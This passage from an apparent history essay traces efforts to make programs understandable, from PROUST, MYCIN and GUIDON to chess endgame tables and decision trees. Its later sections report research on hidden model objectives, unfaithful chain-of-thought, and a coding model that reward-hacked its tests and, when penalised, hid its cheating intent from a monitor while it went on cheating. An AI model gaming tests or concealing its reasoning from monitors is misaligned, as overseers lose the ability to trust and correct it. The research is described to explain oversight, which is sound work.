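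The 94% figure leaves out the 69 programs that PROUST did not comment on. If those programs had as many bugs on average as the others, PROUST found about 63% of all the bugs. The true share was probably lower, since programs that are harder to analyse are likely to have more bugs. Johnson and Soloway saw no fundamental obstacle to reaching 80% overall, but they expected PROUST always to have trouble with rare bugs, methods that were not in its library, and ambiguous cases that only the student could explain. They suggested that students in these cases see a human teacher.

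These were also one-page programs, and PROUST's library was then tailored to this one exercise. A later patent for a rival system, *Method and system for interactive computer science testing*, says that Johnson had convincingly demonstrated PROUST on only one programming problem. Its authors were competitors, but the 1983 results are consistent with this statement.

### Limits on understanding

Some difficulties would have remained even with a bigger library. In 1953, the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem about properties that concern what a program does and that some programs have and others don't. It implies that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. A computer can count a program's lines, for example, but it cannot always determine whether the program prints correct averages or ever makes an improper payment.

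No checker can always tell whether a program prints correct averages. Such a checker could also solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program will ever stop, and Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this. For any program P, one could write a new program that runs P without printing anything and then prints a correct average. The new program prints its average only if P stops, so checking it would show whether P stops.

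Strictly, the theorem applies to computers with unlimited memory. On a real machine, a checker could in principle follow the program until it stopped or returned to an earlier state. But a memory of 1,000 bits has $2^{1000}$ possible states, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Minsky and Papert knew about the halting problem but were not discouraged by it. They pointed out that most accidental endless loops have very simple causes, so a fallible checker could still be useful. A checker can also avoid wrong answers entirely if it is allowed to leave some cases unanswered. This might be enough for an auditor, because a list of the parts the computer could not analyse would show people where to start reading. It is less helpful against a dishonest programmer, who can deliberately write the part he wants to hide in a way that no checker can analyse. An auditor could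 then ask him why he wrote it that way.

Matching also takes a lot of computation. A pattern with five parts could fit a program of 1,000 instructions in nearly $10^{15}$ ways if any instruction could play any part. Data flow immediately rules out most of these, since an instruction that adds to a total must get its value from somewhere. But choices also multiply between patterns. If a program has ten goals and a student might attempt each in three ways, there are $3^{10}$, or 59,049, combinations. Linda Wills, who later worked on the Programmer's Apprentice, showed in her 1992 thesis that the general matching problem belongs to a class for which nobody knows a fast method. Her system still recognised many standard patterns in two Lisp programs of 500 to 1,000 lines.

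Recognition works only where programmers have used familiar patterns. People have the same weakness. Soloway and Kate Ehrlich found in 1984 that expert programmers lost much of their advantage over beginners when a program broke the usual conventions. The 20-year-old systems that organisations most needed to understand contained some ordinary counters and totals, but also patches added for forgotten reasons. A recognition program could have explained the counters and left a person much less to read, but that person would still have had to work out what the patches did.

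### What the researchers wanted

None of the work on recognition was mainly about protecting the public from computers. Minsky and Papert listed three uses for Goldstein's knowledge: better teaching machines, automatic debugging and automatic program writing. Hewitt and Smith wanted to help experts. PROUST was meant to be half of a tutoring system, and the Office of Naval Research and an Army research institute funded it from their training and behavioural research budgets.

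The Programmer's Apprentice came closest to Michie's concern. Rich and Shrobe's paper began with the "complexity barrier", the point at which programs become too complicated for their own programmers to manage. But they treated this as a problem for programmers, and assumed that helping programmers would also improve programs. By 1985 Waters had built an editor, KBEmacs, that let a programmer assemble a program quickly by naming the clichés it should contain. The editor kept a record of the clichés, which could make programs less opaque, but it could also let people write large programs faster than anyone could read them.

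Supporters of proof talked more about danger, and some told De Millo and colleagues that air-traffic control and missile systems justified any amount of effort. But they wanted programs to meet their specifications, which a program for spying on citizens can also do. Michie's working party had hoped that understanding programs would keep people in control of the systems they depended on. The researchers built tools that could have served that purpose, but mostly for the programmers who had written the code or the teachers who were marking it.

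### Networks with no author

Interpretability researchers, who study what trained neural networks compute, often say that their aim is safety. Networks are harder to analyze than the student programs that PROUST analyzed. A network consists of billions of learned weights, with no variable names, comments or separate lines. People chose the training data and the scoring with intentions for the network as a whole. But nobody wrote the individual weights with a purpose in mind, so no engineer can say what a particular weight is for.

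Jack Lindsey, Wes Gurnee and their colleagues at Anthropic described one approach, circuit tracing, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They trained a second network to imitate part of the model Claude 3.5 Haiku using "features", units that tend to respond to something a person can name, such as Texas or numbers ending in 6. They then drew a graph, for a single request, showing which features influenced other features and the answer. This is much like extracting data flow from a Pascal program. To test the graph, they strengthened or weakened features in the original model. When they replaced the features for Texas with those for California, the model's answer to a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas changed from Austin to Sacramento.

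The researchers had no library of standard patterns to match. To add 36 and 59, the model estimated the size of the sum along one path, worked out along another that it ended in 5, and combined the two to get 95. A programmer would be unlikely to write addition this way. Gurnee and other colleagues found an even closer parallel to PROUST later in 2025, when they studied how the same model decides where to break a line of text. The model represents the number of characters in the line as a position along a curve in the space of the network's internal activity, and compares it with another curve that represents the width of the line. PROUST's pattern for a counter would not match this, because the model doesn't count by adding one to a variable.

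Interpretability researchers can repeat an experiment on the same network as often as they like, which Johnson and Soloway could not do with a student's thoughts. But circuit tracing gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the requests that Lindsey and colleagues tried, and each graph explains one request rather than the whole network. Circuit tracing also can't show whether the network has a fault unless somebody specifies what the network should have done. De Millo and colleagues raised this problem of specification in 1979.

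Machines now do some of the reading, as Michie hoped. In July 2025, Anthropic reported on AI agents that audit other models. One of them examined a model with a hidden objective, the same model that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues had given to four human teams. A single agent found the objective in 13% of its attempts. The rate rose to 42% when another agent combined the findings of many parallel investigations.

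Harvey Abramson of the University of British Columbia asked in one of the 1979 letters who would verify the verifier. Supporters of proof eventually had a fairly good answer, because the program that checks each step of a proof can be short enough for people to read. An auditing agent, however, is itself a large neural network. People can check a fault it reports by testing the audited model themselves, but they have no report to start from when it misses one.

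## Programs that explain themselves and teach their users

Michie's third remedy for dependence was research on programs that teach the users of intelligent systems. Users who have learned how a system reaches its conclusions may notice when one is wrong, whereas an audit does not make them better at judging the system's advice. Michie did not describe such a program, but over the next ten years several AI laboratories built something close to one, usually starting from a program that could answer the question "why?".

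### SHRDLU's record of its goals

By 1971, Terry Winograd had already built a program at MIT that could explain itself, called SHRDLU. It controlled a simulated robot arm that moved coloured blocks around a table, and people typed instructions to it in English. To stack a block that had a pyramid on top, SHRDLU first had to clear the block, which meant finding somewhere to put the pyramid. It recorded every action along with the goal it served.

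With this record, SHRDLU could answer "why" by moving up one goal. If the user asked why it had moved the pyramid, it answered that it was clearing the block. To a second "why" it answered that it was building the stack, and to a third, that the user had asked it to. It answered "how" by moving down from a goal and listing the steps.

The answers were true because they came from the goals that had controlled the arm. They were also sufficient, because stacking toy blocks needs no justification. But a doctor who asks why a patient should have a particular drug wants to know more than which goal the program was pursuing.

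### One consultation with MYCIN

Edward Shortliffe and his colleagues at Stanford developed MYCIN in the 1970s to advise doctors on treating serious infections, often before the laboratory had identified the organism. According to *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, one part of the program conducted the consultation, another explained it, and a third let experts add to its knowledge. Most of this knowledge consisted of rules, about 450 by 1979.

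MYCIN worked backwards from what it had to find out. It tried each rule that could settle the current goal, and any condition it could not yet check became a new goal. If no rule could help, it put a question to the doctor. Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, printed part of a consultation in which this chain led to the fifteenth question:

| Goal | What MYCIN did |
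|---|---|
| Identify the organism | tried Rule 003, which needs the organism's category |
| Find its category | tried Rule 037, which needs to know where the patient caught the infection |
| Find out whether the patient caught it in hospital | had no rule for this, so it put question 15 to the doctor |

The doctor typed WHY instead of answering. MYCIN printed Rule 037 in English, listing first the conditions it had already established. The organism was Gram-negative (the result of a standard staining test), rod-shaped, and facultative, meaning it could grow with or without oxygen. If the patient had also caught it outside hospital, there was strong evidence (a certainty of 0.8) that it belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes *E. coli*.

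A second WHY command moved up the chain of reasoning to Rule 003, which used the category to identify the organism. The HOW command moved down the chain, to the support for a conclusion. When the doctor used it to check that the organism was facultative, MYCIN printed that Rule 027 supported this with a certainty of 0.8. For the staining result, it printed "You said so" and the number of the question the doctor had answered.

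### The certainty arithmetic

MYCIN's certainties ran from −1, for definitely false, to 1, for definitely true. If two rules supported the same conclusion with certainties $a$ and $b$, MYCIN combined them like this:

$$C = a + b\,(1 - a)$$

Suppose one rule supports *E. coli* with a certainty of 0.6 and another with 0.4. The first leaves a gap of 0.4 below full certainty, and the second closes four-tenths of that gap:

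$$0.6 + 0.4 \times (1 - 0.6) = 0.76$$

The order of the rules made no difference. MYCIN also gave a rule less weight when its conditions were uncertain, multiplying the rule's certainty by that of its least certain condition. In the consultation above, the organism was facultative with a certainty of 0.8. If the doctor had definitely ruled out a hospital infection, Rule 037 would have supported the Enterobacteriaceae with a certainty of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

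A doctor could also see how each rule changed the running total. In one answer that Scott and colleagues printed, three rules raised the certainty of *E. coli* to 0.47, then 0.55, then 0.74. The formula implies that the last rule's own support was about 0.42.

These numbers look like probabilities but are not, since MYCIN's certainties for the eight possible identities of that organism added up to about 2.5. The formula also treats each rule as separate evidence, so if two rules relied on the same badly stained slide, MYCIN would count the mistake twice. Seeing the two rules agree might then reassure the doctor.

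### Why the explanations matched the program

MYCIN's programmers built its rules from a library of 60 standard components and gave each component a template for turning it into English. To explain a step, MYCIN used these templates to translate the rule it had applied, rather than showing text written in advance. If an expert changed the rule, both the advice and the explanation changed.

MYCIN also kept a record of rules that had failed. When a user asked why it had ruled out streptococcus, the program found the one rule that could have identified the organism as streptococcus and printed the condition that was false. Streptococci are round, and this organism was a rod. Such an answer can teach a student more than the successful rules do, because it shows what would have changed the result.

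In one respect, MYCIN's explanations could fail to match the program. The explanation routines could read the rules but not the code that decided when to use them, so programmers had built their own knowledge of that code into the routines. If someone had changed the code and forgotten to update the routines, MYCIN might have given a false reason for skipping a rule.

### TEIRESIAS and the expert as teacher

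Randall Davis extended these explanations in TEIRESIAS, the subject of his 1976 Stanford thesis, so that an expert could correct MYCIN. A specialist who disagreed with a conclusion could use WHY and HOW to trace it to a faulty or missing rule, then type a new rule in English. TEIRESIAS translated the rule into MYCIN's language and ran the case again.

TEIRESIAS also checked each new rule against "rule models", summaries it generated from the existing rules. For example, rules that identified the bacterium *Pseudomonas* usually included both the staining result and the organism's shape. If the expert's new rule included only the staining result, TEIRESIAS could point this out and suggest adding the shape.

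TEIRESIAS is the best example from this period of an explanation giving someone control over a system, since the expert could act on what he learned. But it needed a user who already knew the right answer. Its rule models described only what earlier experts had usually written. They could catch a careless omission, but if all the earlier rules had the same fault, TEIRESIAS would prompt the expert to repeat it.

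### The blinded test of MYCIN's advice

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared MYCIN with doctors on ten difficult cases of meningitis. A physician unfamiliar with the program's methods chose the cases from hospital records. MYCIN, five members of Stanford's infectious disease faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received, making ten prescriptions per case.

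Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all 100 prescriptions. They did not know who had written them or that one of the prescribers was a computer. Each specialist rated a prescription as equivalent to his own, an acceptable alternative, or unacceptable. The first two count as acceptable here:

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases in which most specialists accepted the treatment, out of 10 | Treatable infections missed |
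|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty member | 50 | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 | 3 | 1 |
| Lowest-rated faculty member | 34 | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 24 | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN received the most ratings of "acceptable", but only two more than the best faculty member, and ten cases are too few to show that it was better. The test does show that its advice was about as good as that of specialists at a leading hospital. It also shows how much specialists disagreed, since they rejected over a third of MYCIN's prescriptions even though it was rated highest. In one case, four of them rejected MYCIN's choice of penicillin alone, while the other four had prescribed the same thing.

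MYCIN also recommended drugs sparingly. Like MYCIN, the doctors who treated the patients never missed a treatable infection, but they gave two or three drugs in eight cases, and in six of those, one drug or none would have been enough.

The specialists saw only the prescriptions, so the test did not measure whether MYCIN's explanations helped anyone. Hospitals never used MYCIN routinely.

### What doctors wanted from a program

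Teach and Shortliffe, in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, published in 1981, asked 146 doctors about computer systems that give medical advice. Of these, 85 had signed up for a course on medical computing at Stanford. The other 61 were Stanford faculty or local doctors affiliated with it, and they were the 41% who replied out of 149. The doctors rated 15 possible requirements for such a system, from −2 for unimportant to +2 for important. Some of the average ratings were:

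| The system should | Average rating |
|---|---|
| explain its decisions to doctors | 1.42 |
| be available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| display an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
| display common sense | 0.75 |
| never make an error in planning treatment | −0.25 |
| never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
| become the standard for acceptable practice | −0.80 |

The doctors thus cared more about explanations than about perfect accuracy. This is reasonable if the explanations help them catch the system's mistakes. But they did not have to choose between an accurate system and one that explained itself, so the ratings do not show how much accuracy they would have given up for explanations.

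The sample was also unusual, because more than half the doctors had chosen to attend a course taught by people who built such systems, and the rest had links with the university where MYCIN was developed. Teach and Shortliffe admitted in a note that they could not generalise with certainty to the whole country, but in their conclusions they claimed there was no reason to expect a national survey to differ much.

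The surveyed doctors also thought it somewhat unlikely that relying on these systems would lead to "cookbook medicine" and weaker judgement, though their answers varied widely. Teach and Shortliffe recommended that systems justify their advice in terms that are "understandable and persuasive". These aims differ, and a persuasive explanation of bad advice makes a doctor more likely to follow it. An explanation that meets both aims therefore helps the patient only when the advice is right or the explanation reveals that it is wrong.

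### GUIDON's lessons

William Clancey joined the MYCIN project in 1975 and built GUIDON, which used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. GUIDON was very close to what Michie had proposed. In *Use of MYCIN's Rules for Tutoring*, Clancey called the original MYCIN a passive teacher because a student could discover its reasoning only by typing one question after another.

GUIDON gave the student a case that MYCIN had already solved. The student requested information about the patient and suggested diagnoses, while GUIDON worked out what MYCIN would have concluded from the same information. It then estimated which of those conclusions the student had reached, based on the student's training and earlier answers and the complexity of each rule. The teaching methods were in a separate set of rules, so GUIDON could in principle teach a different subject with a different expert system.

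In one lesson, the patient had meningitis and serious burns. The student suggested three organisms. GUIDON confirmed that the patient's age pointed to the first and the burns to the second. Age also pointed to the third, so GUIDON tested the student by asking whether catching the infection in hospital supported it too. The student correctly answered no, since a hospital infection was evidence against that organism. GUIDON then asked which facts pointed to two organisms that the student had left out.

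The program could not discuss every rule, so it scored each by how interesting it would be at that moment. A rule that strongly contradicted an earlier belief scored 0.90, while one that hardly changed anything scored 0.05.

Experts had also added background text to some rules. For the rule about burns, they explained that a burn is sterile for a short time, and that by the fifth day bacteria have invaded the tissue underneath. MYCIN did not use this text to reach its conclusions, and GUIDON could only print it.

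### Why a true explanation did not teach

Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, recalled that one simple rule puzzled him soon after he joined the MYCIN project. The rule was that MYCIN should not prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to young children. He knew what the words meant, but not why the rule was correct. Typing WHY would not have helped, because MYCIN could only print the rule again or show which goal it served.

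Doctors avoid giving tetracycline to children because it binds to growing bones and teeth and can permanently discolour the teeth. Clancey pointed out in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an article first published in 1983, that a doctor who knows this reason also knows when to break the rule. Saving a child from a potentially fatal infection that only tetracycline can cure matters more than avoiding stained teeth, but a doctor who has learned only the rule might withhold the drug and let the child die.

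The order of MYCIN's questions was misleading in another way. One rule checked that the patient was over 17 before it considered whether he was an alcoholic. Its author had assumed that children are not alcoholics, but the rule did not state this. MYCIN also asked about brain surgery before alcoholism, only because it tried the rules in numerical order and someone had entered the surgery rule first. A student watching a consultation could not tell which order came from medical judgement and which was an accident.

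Clancey found that the certainty number on a rule about causes often combined how likely a disease was with how dangerous it would be to overlook it. A certainty of 0.5 might therefore mean that the disease was fairly common, or that it was rare but deadly.

The lack of reasons in MYCIN's rules reflected how doctors think, and was not simply an oversight by its programmers. When Clancey asked doctors to justify rules that they believed and followed, they often could not, or answered so slowly that they were clearly not describing steps they normally took. Experts leave these steps out because they rarely change from one patient to the next. This makes experts faster at ordinary cases, but they may struggle with unusual ones. In one outbreak, people around San Francisco developed a form of meningitis that normally affects only those who have visited the San Joaquin Valley. MYCIN's rules could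 not account for this, but a person who understood how the disease spreads could work out that unusual winds had carried the organisms to the city.

An explanation can also teach well without being true. Medical students learned that low glucose in the spinal fluid suggests bacterial meningitis by imagining that the bacteria had eaten the glucose. Researchers had shown that this explanation was wrong, but it still helped students remember the rule. MYCIN's explanations, by contrast, described its reasoning accurately but were hard to learn medicine from.

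Clancey and his colleagues rebuilt MYCIN's knowledge as a new system, NEOMYCIN, which stored the strategy for making a diagnosis separately from the medical facts. They spent many hours with the original authors recovering what the rules had been for. Weizenbaum had described the same problem in 1972, but in his account the authors were no longer available to ask.

In 1993, Clancey said that he should have started with a simpler experiment. He would have given MYCIN to medical students, shown them what it could do, and challenged them to find real cases where it failed and explain why. This would probably have been a better remedy for dependence than GUIDON, which measured students by how closely they agreed with MYCIN.

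### Swartout's XPLAIN

William Swartout, at MIT, wanted a program to be able to explain the reasons for its instructions. He worked with an existing program that advised doctors on digitalis, a heart drug whose useful dose is close to its poisonous one. The program lowered the dose if the patient had too much calcium in the blood. It could translate that instruction into English but could not justify it, because the programmer had not included the reasons in the program.

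Swartout's solution, published in 1983, was to have a computer write the program and record how it did so. His system, XPLAIN, started with facts about causes and general principles. One fact was that digitalis and extra calcium both make the heart more likely to start beats in the wrong place, which can lead to a fatal rhythm. One principle was that the dose should be lower if the patient has a condition that adds to one of the drug's dangers.

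XPLAIN combined the facts with the principles to produce the instructions. It used the principle above to produce one check for high calcium and another for low potassium. When a doctor asked why the program needed the calcium level, XPLAIN looked up the facts from which it had derived that check and explained that calcium and digitalis increase the same danger. MYCIN could not give this kind of answer about tetracycline. The explanation was also faithful, because the reason it gave had helped to produce the instruction.

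Swartout's method required someone to state all the facts and principles precisely enough for a computer to build a working program from them, and he did this for only part of the digitalis program. The method could not explain programs that people had already written, which were the ones organisations depended on. It also needed known causes, but some good medical rules rest only on the observation that two things tend to occur together. XPLAIN could show that an instruction followed from its medical knowledge, but not that the knowledge was correct.

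Wallis and Shortliffe (1981) tried an approach at Stanford that required less work. They built a prototype that reasoned from rules about causes and adjusted its explanations to suit the user, so a doctor and a patient might get different accounts of the same conclusion. People still had to write out the causes by hand.

### The reasoning text of present models

Current AI models can easily give the kind of reason that MYCIN lacked. If someone asks one why young children should not have tetracycline, it will usually describe the effect on teeth, because that explanation appears often in the text it learned from. This makes it a much better teacher than MYCIN. But the model may not have used this reason when it recommended a different drug.

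After tracing the unusual way an Anthropic model added 36 and 59, Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got 95. Its answer described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school, which did not match the method they had traced. The model had learned how people explain addition separately from how to add.

In that case, the model gave its explanation afterwards. Many models now also write out their reasoning before they answer, in text that researchers call a chain of thought. A model produces this text one small piece at a time, and each piece becomes part of the input for the next. The text can therefore help the model reach its answer, much as notes on paper help a person with a long calculation. But the billions of operations that produce each piece do not appear in the text. A chain of thought may leave out what decided the answer, whereas a MYCIN trace listed the rules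 that produced the conclusion.

Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models each multiple-choice question twice, once without a hint and once with one, such as an answer hidden in the accompanying data. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had almost certainly influenced it, and the researchers checked whether its reasoning text mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in about 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. The reasoning texts that left out the hint tended to be longer, so a lack of space doesn't explain the omissions.

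Both models are now old, and a model can use a hint without writing anything down. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that tasks too hard for a model to do without written steps are different, because the text is then part of the computation. They found that models had difficulty hiding what they were doing on such tasks. If they are right, the reasoning text is most reliable for long and complicated tasks, which include many of the most dangerous ones.

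Reasoning text can also help a supervisor even when it is incomplete. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used one model to monitor another that was learning to write programs and had found ways to pass the tests without solving the problems. The monitor caught 95% of this cheating when it could read the other model's reasoning, and 60% when it could see only the actions. METR's investigators likewise relied on recorded reasoning when they studied the attack on Hugging Face.

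Baker and colleagues also tried to improve the model by penalising it in training whenever the monitor found an intention to cheat in its reasoning. The model learned to leave the intention out of its reasoning but went on cheating. MYCIN could not have learned to do this, because nothing in the program rewarded it for explanations that people liked. Later in 2025, in a paper led by Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, more than 40 researchers from several companies and universities warned that the chance to monitor models by reading their reasoning was fragile. They asked developers to consider how each change in training would affect such monitoring.

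OpenAI's September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra is part of this work on whether people can monitor a model's reasoning. It is the developer's own assessment, and outsiders would need the full reasoning text to check it. OpenAI has usually shown users of its reasoning models only a summary of that text, and even the full text may omit what decided the answer. A doctor who typed WHY to MYCIN, by contrast, saw the rule it was using.

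## Machine knowledge that people cannot follow

MYCIN could answer a doctor who typed WHY because people had written its rules. By the late 1970s, Michie was more worried about systems that give correct answers but cannot show a rule behind them. He argued that such a system may be useless to the people responsible for it, because its knowledge is in a form that no person can use. *Problems of the Conceptual Interface Between Machine and Human Problem-Solvers* (Michie, 1980) named the problem, and *The Creative Computer* (Michie and Johnston, 1984) explained it to general readers, mainly through chess.

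### Solving a game from the end

A computer can solve some games completely by working backwards. Suppose two players take turns removing one, two or three counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A player who faces an empty pile has lost. A player facing one, two or three counters can take them all and win. With four counters, every move leaves the opponent a winning pile, so the player to move loses. By the same reasoning, five, six and seven are wins and eight is a loss.

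A computer could fill in a table for a million counters this way. A person would soon notice that the losing piles are the multiples of four, and could then do without the table.

The method also works for chess endgames, in which only a few pieces remain. Thomas Ströhlein had computed several such tables in Munich by 1970. Ken Thompson, who later gave the lecture about the altered compiler, made one for king and queen against king and rook. Including illegal positions, there are $64^4$ ways to place four pieces on 64 squares, or about 16.8 million. Treating mirror images as the same position leaves about 4.2 million, close to the four million that Michie and Johnston give for Thompson's table.

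The computer first marks the positions in which the queen's side has already won, by checkmate or by safely capturing the rook. It then looks for positions one move earlier, and repeats this until it finds no more wins. Let $W(p)$ be the number of moves the queen's side needs to win from position $p$ when it is its turn, and $L(q)$ the number it still needs from position $q$ when the rook's side is to move. Finished positions have $L = 0$, and for the rest

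$$W(p) = 1 + \min_{q} L(q) \qquad\qquad L(q) = \max_{p} W(p)$$

The minimum is over the positions that the queen's side can reach in one move, and the maximum is over those that the rook's side can reach in one move. If the defender has three moves, which lose in 4, 9 and 17 moves, the table selects the one that loses in 17, and the length of the loss is the only reason it contains for the choice.

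### Masters against the table

Thompson demonstrated his table at a computing conference in Toronto in 1977. According to textbooks, the queen wins except from a few special positions, and a master should have no trouble winning. Thompson invited two masters to play the queen's side: Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence champion, and Lawrence Day, the Canadian champion. They failed to win after many attempts, although every position they faced was winning.

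Players learn never to separate the king and rook in this endgame, because the rook needs protection. But the table's moves repeatedly separated them. Thompson could only answer "It's in the table" when Berliner and Day asked him for the strategy behind this.

Walter Browne, a grandmaster and several times champion of the United States, did better. Thompson bet him $100 that he could not win within 50 moves, the limit under the rules of chess when nobody captures a piece or moves a pawn. Browne started from a position that perfect play wins in 31 moves, but after 45 moves he saw that he would not finish in time. He studied the endgame, came back a few weeks later to play from a different position, and captured the rook on the fiftieth move.

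Browne's second game suggests that the table was less impenetrable than Michie and Johnston made it sound. A strong player could learn from it without an explanation, though Browne still took far more moves than necessary to win. Later tables were harder to learn from. In the 1980s Thompson showed that two bishops can beat a knight from positions that players had considered drawn since 1851, though the win can take as many as 66 moves. By 2012 a group in Moscow had tables for seven pieces, in which the longest forced mate takes 549 moves.

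Beating a perfect defender is also harder than supervising one. A supervisor only needs to know whether the table is right, and a short program can check this by testing every entry against the two equations above. Nobody has to understand the strategy, just as nobody has to read the 200,000 lines of the seL4 proof. This works only because the rules of chess define a win exactly, and there are no such equations for checking whether a computer was right to send a flight to Dallas.

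### The human window

Michie and Johnston thought people could follow a program only if it stayed within limits on both memory and calculation. A table such as Thompson's needs an enormous memory but almost no calculation, while a program that searches ahead needs a lot of calculation but little memory. They called the narrow range in between the "human window", where both the stored knowledge and the reasoning are small enough for a person to manage.

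They also estimated the limits of human thinking, though they thought their figures might be wrong by half. A person makes about 18 mental discriminations a second, keeps about seven items in short-term memory, and stores at most about ten billion bits (yes-or-no choices) by the age of 50. A chess program that examined a million positions before moving could print all of them as its reason, but a person would need more than 15 hours to glance at each one, at 18 a second. Thompson's chess program Belle examined several million positions before every move.

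Michie and Johnston's figure for human memory is less convincing. Each of the table's four million entries needs about 27 bits for the position and the best move, or roughly 110 million bits in all. By their estimate, a person could store this many times over, yet nobody could learn the table. Herbert Simon and William Chase estimated that a chess master knows about 50,000 patterns, which take many years to acquire. That is a better guide to how much a person can learn, and the table has more than 80 times as many entries.

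A program's performance does not determine whether it is inside the window. The rule about multiples of four, for example, is inside it and plays perfectly. Many engineers saw no reason to aim for the window, since machines and brains are good at different things and the best method for one will rarely suit the other. Michie and Johnston replied that computing was getting cheaper while human labor was not, so it made sense to trade some machine efficiency for clarity. They expected economic pressure to produce "ultra-clever" systems that did their jobs efficiently but that nobody could follow, and they thought society would face this danger before it faced Good's self-improving machine.

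Their reply addresses wasted computing time but not the worse decisions that a simpler program sometimes makes. They mentioned a program for diagnosing acute abdominal pain that doctors used only under pressure from higher authority, because it could not explain its diagnoses. This was probably the program that Tim de Dombal and his colleagues developed at Leeds. In a trial published in 1972, it diagnosed 92% of 304 patients correctly, compared with 80% for the most senior doctor on each case. A 1986 study found that after eight hospitals introduced it, the share of doctors' initial diagnoses that were right rose from 46% to 65%. Some of this improvement came from better forms and from telling the doctors how they were doing, but the program was clearly of some use. Surgeons usually find out within days whether a diagnosis was right, so they can learn how much to trust a program that does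 not explain its diagnoses.

Michie and Johnston accepted this for simpler work, such as scheduling jobs in a factory. But they insisted that a system's decisions be "not only scrutable but refutable" where lives were at stake or where a person and a machine had to solve a problem together. For example, an officer who hears that twenty missiles are approaching has to be able to ask what the system based that conclusion on.

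### A steel mill, a reactor and two warning systems

Michie had already looked for real cases with Danny Kopec, a chess master who had studied under him at Edinburgh. In 1983 they wrote a report for the European Commission, "Mismatch between Machine Representations and Human Concepts". Its cases included a Dutch steelworks, the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, American air traffic control and American missile warning.

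At the Hoogovens steelworks, operators supervised a computer-controlled mill that rolled hot steel into strip. They did not fully understand the control programs, so they stood back until something was plainly wrong and intervened too late. Output fell below that of mills with older controls. This account goes back to a 1976 study by Hoogovens and British Steel. The study was not independent, though a company has little reason to invent a failure of its own expensive equipment. Comparing mills also cannot show how much of the lost output was due to the operators' confusion.

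At Three Mile Island, in March 1979, a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape for more than two hours. Michie and Johnston blamed the operators' mistakes on the flood of alarms, readings and print-outs. The presidential commission's findings support them. More than a hundred alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the printer that recorded them fell over two hours behind. But a control-room light also misled the operators, because it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The emergency pumps had correctly started automatically, but the operators cut them back because they thought the system held too much water. That decision fits Michie's diagnosis better than the flood of alarms does, although the reason for starting the pumps was simple and engineers could easily have displayed it.

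The Federal Aviation Administration planned an air traffic control system that would eventually direct most flights automatically, with controllers handling the exceptions. RAND researchers objected in 1981. They predicted that controllers would not know enough about the traffic to take over when the system failed, and proposed that people and computers share the work. The agency never built the fully automatic version. Controllers later received a tool that predicts conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead, but they decide how to respond.

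The missile warnings fit the diagnosis least well. On 9 November 1979, data from a training exercise entered the live system, and screens showed a large Soviet attack. In June 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip produced two more false alarms. A Senate report that October traced the alarms to these causes, neither of which involved reasoning too complicated for people to follow. Officers could reject the warnings without an explanation from the system because they checked the satellites and radars directly, and these had detected nothing.

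Only the steel mill clearly shows people failing to supervise a system because they did not understand how it worked. Eleven years after Kopec and Michie's report, Vlaanderen wrote in *The Mismatch Between Human and Machine Knowledge* (1994) that AI researchers had still paid little attention to the problem.

### Decision trees and their named parts

Michie's remedy was to have computers learn from correct examples, such as the entries in a chess table, and express the result as rules that people could read. He set this as a challenge at Stanford in the late 1970s. Ross Quinlan, an Australian computer scientist, responded with ID3, a program that builds decision trees. A decision tree is a series of questions in which each answer determines the next.

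ID3 chooses the question that leaves the least uncertainty. If a share $p$ of the examples are wins, the uncertainty in bits is

$$H = -p \log_2 p - (1 - p)\log_2 (1 - p)$$

Suppose there are 16 positions, eight of them wins, so the uncertainty $H$ is 1. One question divides them into two groups of eight, with seven wins in one and one in the other, which leaves an uncertainty of 0.54. Another also gives two groups of eight, but with five wins and three, which leaves 0.95. ID3 uses the first question because it leaves less uncertainty, then repeats the procedure within each group.

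For one problem in the chess endgame of king and rook against king and knight, Quinlan described 1.4 million positions by 49 yes-or-no attributes, and a decision tree of about 150 nodes classified them all correctly. The tree was far smaller than a table of the positions, but chess experts still had difficulty understanding such trees, according to *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020).

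Part of the trouble is that a tree has to repeat itself. Suppose a position is a win if at least one of several pairs of conditions holds, such as "the pawn can advance *and* the king protects it". The tree asks about one pair, and there are two ways for that pair to fail. It then needs a full copy of all the remaining questions after each failure. A person who gave each pair a name could ask about the pairs separately:

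| Pairs of conditions | Questions in a single tree | Questions with named parts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 30 | 12 |
| 8 | 510 | 24 |

Alen Shapiro and Tim Niblett used this idea in 1982 for the chess endgame of king and pawn against king. In their method, structured induction, an expert first divides the problem into smaller ones and names them. ID3 then learns a small decision tree for each, and a top-level tree combines their answers. Shapiro went on to a harder endgame, in which a pawn one step from becoming a queen faces a rook. He described 3,196 different cases by 36 attributes. He and Michie also had the program comment on its decisions in English, using the expert's names for the smaller problems.

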